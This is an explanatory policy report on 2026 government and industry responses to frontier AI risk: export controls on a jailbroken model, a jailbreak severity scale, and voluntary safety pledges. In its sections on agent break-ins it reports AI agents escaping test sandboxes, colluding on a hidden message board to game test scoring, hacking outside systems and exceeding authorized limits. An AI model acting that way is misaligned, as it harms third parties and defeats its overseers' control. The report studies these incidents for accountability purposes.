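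The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That description fits a frontier model more naturally, but Anthropic would need a license only if giving someone access to the model counts as an export.

When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model typically runs on a server in the United States, so its weights stay there and only the answer crosses the border. For a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The legal question is therefore whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

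The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it probably does not. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay predicts that Commerce will reply that users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

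That comparison helps Anthropic, but it holds only if distilling a model takes about as much work as reconstructing source code. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models through distillation. As distillation gets easier, access to a model becomes more like a transfer of the technology.

Rozenshtein describes another legal argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This could justify controls on particular answers. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides dispute.

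Controlling the weights would be legally simpler but would achieve less. Customers never receive them, so the control would reach only Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed for the repair. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This also suggests that Congress saw a gap in the law, since the bill would add little if existing rules already covered such use. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as novel and uncertain.

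### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and it called the loss of Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that its lawyers argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. They also disputed that using a model over the internet is a release.

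Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. A short restriction can easily end without court review, because the government can lift it before a judge decides.

Four House members had already written to Lutnick on June 18: Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked him 12 questions, including what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency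 and public-notice process that the emerging-technology statute requires.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to formally approve "is informed" letters. His testimony covered how the bureau handles licenses, but it left open whether the statute required a separate process before Commerce could treat the models as emerging technology.

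Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. If CAISI did praise Fable's original safeguards, as Anthropic says, Commerce would have to explain why it still judged the model too risky to share with foreigners. There may be a good reason, since a strong filter can still let through one very damaging result, but Commerce has not published the evaluation.

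### What the restriction achieved and cost

In response to the restriction, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, a chance to test the models' safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that it had taken just two weeks to reach the partial release.

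It is much less clear that the ban was necessary for any of this. If Anthropic had refused to make a fix, the ban changed its mind. But if Anthropic's source is right that the company never refused, a request with a few days' notice might have produced the same classifier. Some of the promised cooperation also continued work that Anthropic says it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

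Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", was unavailable for almost 19 days. The repair still affects users, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The shutdown also took a tool away from people who defend computer systems. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote that the Firefox team had fixed, in a single browser release, 271 bugs found with an earlier version, Mythos Preview. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless in a letter, which Krikorian describes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The fixes are evidence that such models can help defenders, but they don't measure how many repairs the June shutdown delayed.

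Attackers could use other models. Krikorian cites a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In the week of the ban or days afterward, two Chinese companies released comparable models that anyone could download. He concedes that none of this proves these models matched Mythos, and that an export control can gain some time. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the restriction gained no time against the specific flaw that prompted it, because other models could already do the same thing.

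Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its defenses on an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the June dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Software engineers have a standard scale for rating vulnerabilities, but the AI industry had none for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

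Four scores determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have received a higher rating, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

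Other AI models count as existing tools, so the Amazon finding would probably score at or near zero if Anthropic's account of its tests is right. If the officials' account is right, it would score much higher. Both sides can use the scale to state their claims, but tests are still needed to determine the score.

The choice of baseline is also a policy decision. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which measures what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, from a capability-based approach, which restricts a dangerous capability wherever it appears. The draft scale adopts the incremental approach. This keeps restrictions rare and avoids punishing one company for something every competitor offers. But several developers could release the same dangerous capability and each defend its release by citing the others. California's definition of catastrophic risk rules out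 that excuse. Hoefer adds that waiting for proof of a new capability may mean acting too late, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

### OpenAI's delay and the threat of another order

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it widely. OpenAI said that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. The deeplearning.ai article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the partners were around 20 organizations, all approved by the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the request followed concerns from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the administration would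 approve customers case by case.

OpenAI agreed to the delay but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, DW reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, about two weeks after the preview. This intervention was much gentler than the order to Anthropic, since OpenAI kept control of its model and had time to plan, and no existing customer lost a product.

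It is unclear how voluntary the government's request to OpenAI was. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI did not need approval, because "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). But OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order.

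Kessler was more direct in July. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June executive order. He expected more rules on frontier releases, but told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, a developer that declines the voluntary review risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

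## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

Governments responded mostly with investigations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by using software, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US senator and Australian authorities all looked into the incidents, and California sued OpenAI in November. By late November, no authority had fined a developer over the break-ins or publicly ordered one to fix or halt anything.

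### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandbox on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

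OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

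On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models was Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Google disclosed a breach.

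Some incidents involved governments directly. OpenAI's agents hacked government websites, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. In July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not reveal this until October. Anthropic agents also tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website, according to a *New York Times* report repeated in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

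An OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion in September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI had not told Australia promptly, whereas it notified Hugging Face, another victim, on the day it found the connection.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack

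OpenAI has published enough dates to show how knowledge of the problem moved through the company.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for each other | An internal team saw examples of both |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
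| July 4–5 | An internal service failed late on July 4 after heavy use by agents, and an alert followed on July 5 | Responders found on July 5 that someone had taken administrator control of it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs | The leaders handling the incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
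| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents' role | It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

OpenAI had seen similar behavior outside this series of tests. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Staff had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, then followed a conflicting instruction in the task and posted the results on a public website. In another case, the model got past a security check while trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and told the user it was doing so.

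OpenAI paused staff access to that model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since. That report may have been accurate despite the attack on Hugging Face, because it covered staff use of one model and the attack came from agents in a hacking test. But the company already knew that a persistent model might try to escape a sandbox when it could not finish its task any other way.

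Whether OpenAI knew about the risk beforehand depends on which employees' knowledge counts. An internal team had seen agents with forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The people responsible for the July 5 response apparently had not heard about this, although they knew that an internal system had been taken over. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had not yet understood the wider implications. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

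California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's dates support the claim that the attack was foreseeable, at least from July 5. Within two days, which was fast, the company repaired the flaws it had identified. But it then restarted the tests without knowing whether agents would find another way out, and they found one the next day. OpenAI had therefore left the general risk of escape unaddressed, even though it had fixed one route.

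The dates don't show whether executives knowingly accepted that risk. OpenAI wrote the account itself, and its agreement with the METR and Redwood investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation from their review. The investigators could confirm much of what the agents did from July 7 to 13, but not whether managers should have stopped the tests in June. Internal messages and testimony could show whether they should have, so the later subpoenas and lawsuit may be more useful than another technical report.

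A duty to report incidents might not have brought officials in soon enough either. If a 15-day deadline like California's had started with the June 27 alert, it would have expired on July 12, in the middle of the attack. A deadline counted from late May would have given officials almost a month's notice before the attack, but only if the law required companies to report an escape that had not yet hurt anyone.

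### Investigations by the states and Congress

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

In August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, as City & State PA (2026) reported. The coalition asked for information, arguing that the company's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama's attorney general went further and sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of August 24.

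Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate inquiry can expose what a company knew and build support for a law, but a senator cannot order a company to change its tests.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing violates the state's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replied that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it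 out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

California is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The changes would include better monitoring and secure test environments (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though counting every misled customer separately could make it far larger. If California wins, the court-ordered changes would matter more for safety than the penalties.

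Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that had apparently got into banks. 24 Chasa relayed her statement from Reuters in *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. She would not name the other companies or the banks, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

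### Federal and foreign action

The FTC, which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, confirmed an industry-wide investigation on September 30. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, whose staff had just investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters, cited by Infobae, called the investigation the first official US enforcement action on out-of-control AI agents. It had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

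On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, which suggests it is examining what the companies told customers as well as how they ran their tests. On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of November 4, it had taken no formal action against either company.

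The one broad federal order dealt with reporting safety incidents. Infobae, citing Axios, wrote that a White House task force co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told all AI companies to report them immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed reporting some earlier incidents. The order could give officials more time to respond to the next incident, but it does not require a developer to stop a dangerous test.

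In Australia, the Medicare intrusion led to a hearing on October 6. The European Commission sent information requests. The main Canadian action against OpenAI, a lawsuit by British Columbia, concerns a mass school shooting rather than the break-ins. It alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A lawsuit that eight US states filed in October is also unrelated to the break-ins and concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, including children.

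### Why the response was slower than in June

In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company. Alabama issued a subpoena about five weeks later, the FTC made its demands after twelve weeks, and California sued after almost seventeen. These responses were slower and weaker than the one in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models within a day of its first calls, even though the break-in was better documented than the disputed flaw behind the June restrictions.

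One reason is that the immediate danger had changed. Fable 5 was on sale to the public when Commerce acted, so a restriction could stop future misuse. By the time OpenAI disclosed the July attack, it had begun shutting down the tests, and it soon paused work on the main model involved, so an emergency halt would have added little. This explanation is less convincing for the autumn, after developers had disclosed more incidents and California had counted dozens.

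The law also made June's response easier. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, and OpenAI had never offered the research model to customers. A license requirement would have affected OpenAI's foreign employees but would not have made the sandbox safer. Congress had not given any official a power designed to halt tests inside a company, one of the gaps the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to fill. But even without a new law, officials could have asked OpenAI to let outsiders check its sandbox before it resumed testing, just as they had asked it in June to delay GPT-5.6.

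The companies' conduct may also have affected how governments responded. Officials say Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5, which Anthropic's side denies. OpenAI quickly told Hugging Face about its role, published a long account and let in outside investigators. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to go easier on companies that cooperate. But California's allegation that OpenAI stonewalled, and the delay in telling Australia, are reasons not to give OpenAI too much credit.

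Critics can point to the administration's earlier fights with Anthropic as a sign of political hostility, and the company told investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. In July, however, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had broken into outside systems. That would have given a hostile Commerce Department a much better reason for a second order than the disputed jailbreak had given it for the first. No second order is publicly known, which is evidence against hostility as the main cause. The FTC has also sent document demands to both companies.

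Officials may have seen the break-ins as ordinary corporate carelessness, which the law usually handles after the fact. Ferguson told Reuters that companies must be held accountable for harm their chatbots cause, and that the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. OpenAI said "no human directed" the agents' actions. Both descriptions can be partly true, because OpenAI told the agents to solve hacking problems but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Ferguson's view makes it easier to hold the company responsible. But it is a poor reason for governments to wait, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agent was following instructions.

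## How well do company safety policies and industry pledges work without government?

Company policies and pledges have led to real restraint, but only when the companies chose it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back new models and let in outside evaluators although no law required them to, mostly after their models had caused trouble. Each company decided for itself when to resume, and Anthropic had dropped its firmest promise to pause months earlier. The joint pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026 carry no penalties, and by early December the newest one had produced deadlines but few results.

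### From test to safeguard

Under a safety framework, a company tests its model for certain capabilities and compares the results with a threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds the safeguards its framework calls for, or holds the model back until it can. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* traces the approach to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, after which other leading developers wrote their own versions.

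Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has such a framework, which bars it from selling a model that can write code for attacking water plants until a filter stops 99% of attempts to get that code. Testers find that the new model can write such code and the first filter stops only 90% of attempts. Larkfield has to improve the filter or delay the launch. Writing the figure down beforehand helps because managers who see the results a week before launch will be tempted to decide that 90% is good enough.

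But Larkfield chose the 99% figure itself, and it also chooses the tests. If its staff make only a few hundred crude attempts to get around the filter, it may pass even if a skilled attacker could get around it given a month.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time, because its evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. No federal law required the company to test for this or to act on the result.

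### Promises that a company can rewrite

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was supposed to include "warning sign evaluations" to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4. At the release, the policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked those detailed evaluations. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but not in its main list of revisions.

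That was a modest retreat, since the model on sale did get its protections. The February 2026 revision went much further, dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

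This condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom have one. If two equally advanced companies both adopted this condition, neither would have to stop, even if both found the same danger in their models.

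OpenAI also gave itself an escape clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a rival already sells a model that writes the same attack code, Larkfield's delay costs it sales and does little to protect the water plants. A company may also be more honest if it promises only what it would do under pressure. But the clauses let each company judge how careful its rivals are, which it can't easily see and has a commercial reason to underestimate, so the argument better supports a rule that binds all the companies.

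### What the companies held back in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Both the paused training and the planned run involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. After its models breached three organizations, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practice, for several weeks.

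Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused work again that month, saying it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

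Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What the company held back | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | Harm: the break-in at Hugging Face |
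| August 31 | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Harm: break-ins at three organizations |
| By September 25 | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's unauthorized contact with an outside system |
| September 28 | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests, with no reported harm from this model |
| November 30 | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

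Each of the first three pauses followed an accident, so it could only prevent another one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for self-regulation, because the company acted when it disliked the test results, before any customer could misuse the model. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about the model.

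OpenAI had responded very differently to warnings earlier in the year. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The company seems to have taken staff warnings more seriously after it had suffered a public failure.

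It is also unclear how far OpenAI went in September. Sanger says the company ended work on GPT-6.1 Astra, while Reuters reported only that it had shelved the release. If staff can still use the model, OpenAI has protected its customers, but the model could still exceed its limits inside the company.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would move the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security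 by January, and smaller research projects would continue.

Anthropic set aside the extra time for safety and security work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited staff use of one model while testing continued. It had still announced two upgraded models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

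Six weeks is a short time given how fast the work is moving. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If that pace held for a year and Anthropic stopped work for six weeks of it, the other 46 weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

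Amodei called the delays costly, but investors did not seem to mind. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading can have many causes, so this is weak evidence that caution helps a company's share price, but it does count against the claim that shareholders will always punish caution.

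The larger doubt is whether the restraint will last. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop its successors. He wants the law to initially require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

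None of this happened in the absence of government, either. Commerce had taken Anthropic's models off the market in June, and the FTC had opened its investigation during the summer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra around the time AI executives were preparing to meet President Trump. The companies may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of regulation or both. Their public statements don't show which, and how they would behave if no government were watching is still unknown.

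### Three joint pledges

Companies made the first of the three joint pledges, a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, in two rounds in July and September 2023. They promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than the company's current best. If Larkfield released a cheaper model that was weaker than its best but could write the same attack code, the red-teaming promise would not apply. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and Congress has yet to pass any.

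At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the British and South Korean governments announced the pledge. The signers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed, and the February 2026 revision of its safety policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the company sets its own thresholds, and the pledge did not assign anyone to decide whether a company's policy conflicts with it.

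The third pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text, which describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to keep models from hacking outside systems.
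2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

This structure is a sensible way to find an unaddressed risk. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's early warnings apparently did not reach the people who needed them. A team with authority over all the controls might have passed the warnings on, and a board committee could have asked why testing had resumed.

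The wording is much weaker than the structure. The companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove them false. The committee negotiates binding security agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He found the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly on standards. The text ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", but that statement includes no date or measure of success.

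Lawyers reached a similar view. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Sanger writes that the companies went beyond the 2023 pledge by agreeing to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. But the clause on outside review that The Tribune quotes is vaguer, and a company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits once a year.

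Companies that did not sign the accord have no duties under it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft did join a newer pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the pledge as ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

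### Have the companies kept their word?

The Seoul pledge offers a simple test because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Twenty had signed the pledge, so more than a year and a half after the summit, at least eight signers had not published a framework.

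Publishing a framework is also easier than making and keeping strong commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of SaferAI, examined what the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the process. This method can reveal empty promises, such as a threshold with no action attached. But it assesses only the documents, so a company could score well with a strict framework and then ignore it.

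Outsiders need access to a company to check its conduct. In an early example, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic invited these evaluators, and without a law requiring their access, it could end the arrangement if it disliked what they found.

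The main sign of progress on the accord as a whole is a timetable. Members of the administration's AI task force met all six companies on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

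These dates make the pledge easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on January 1 or does not. The order of the steps is odd, though, because the auditors could be in place a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to check against, and the board committees may review compliance with standards that are only days old. The first reviews will probably show whether each company has set up its controls. It will be harder to determine whether those controls would catch an escaping agent, and the timetable sets no date for doing so.

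### The case for pledges

Companies can adopt pledges quickly. The six companies signed the accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI legislation, according to Duball. A statute with detailed technical requirements could become obsolete too, whereas a company can change its tests within days of learning about a new kind of attack.

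Developers also know things that officials don't. National Law Review cites this as a reason for independent audits, which let the company design its own safeguards while someone else checks that they work. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the signers themselves wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If the companies try the four layers first, legislators could later require the parts that worked.

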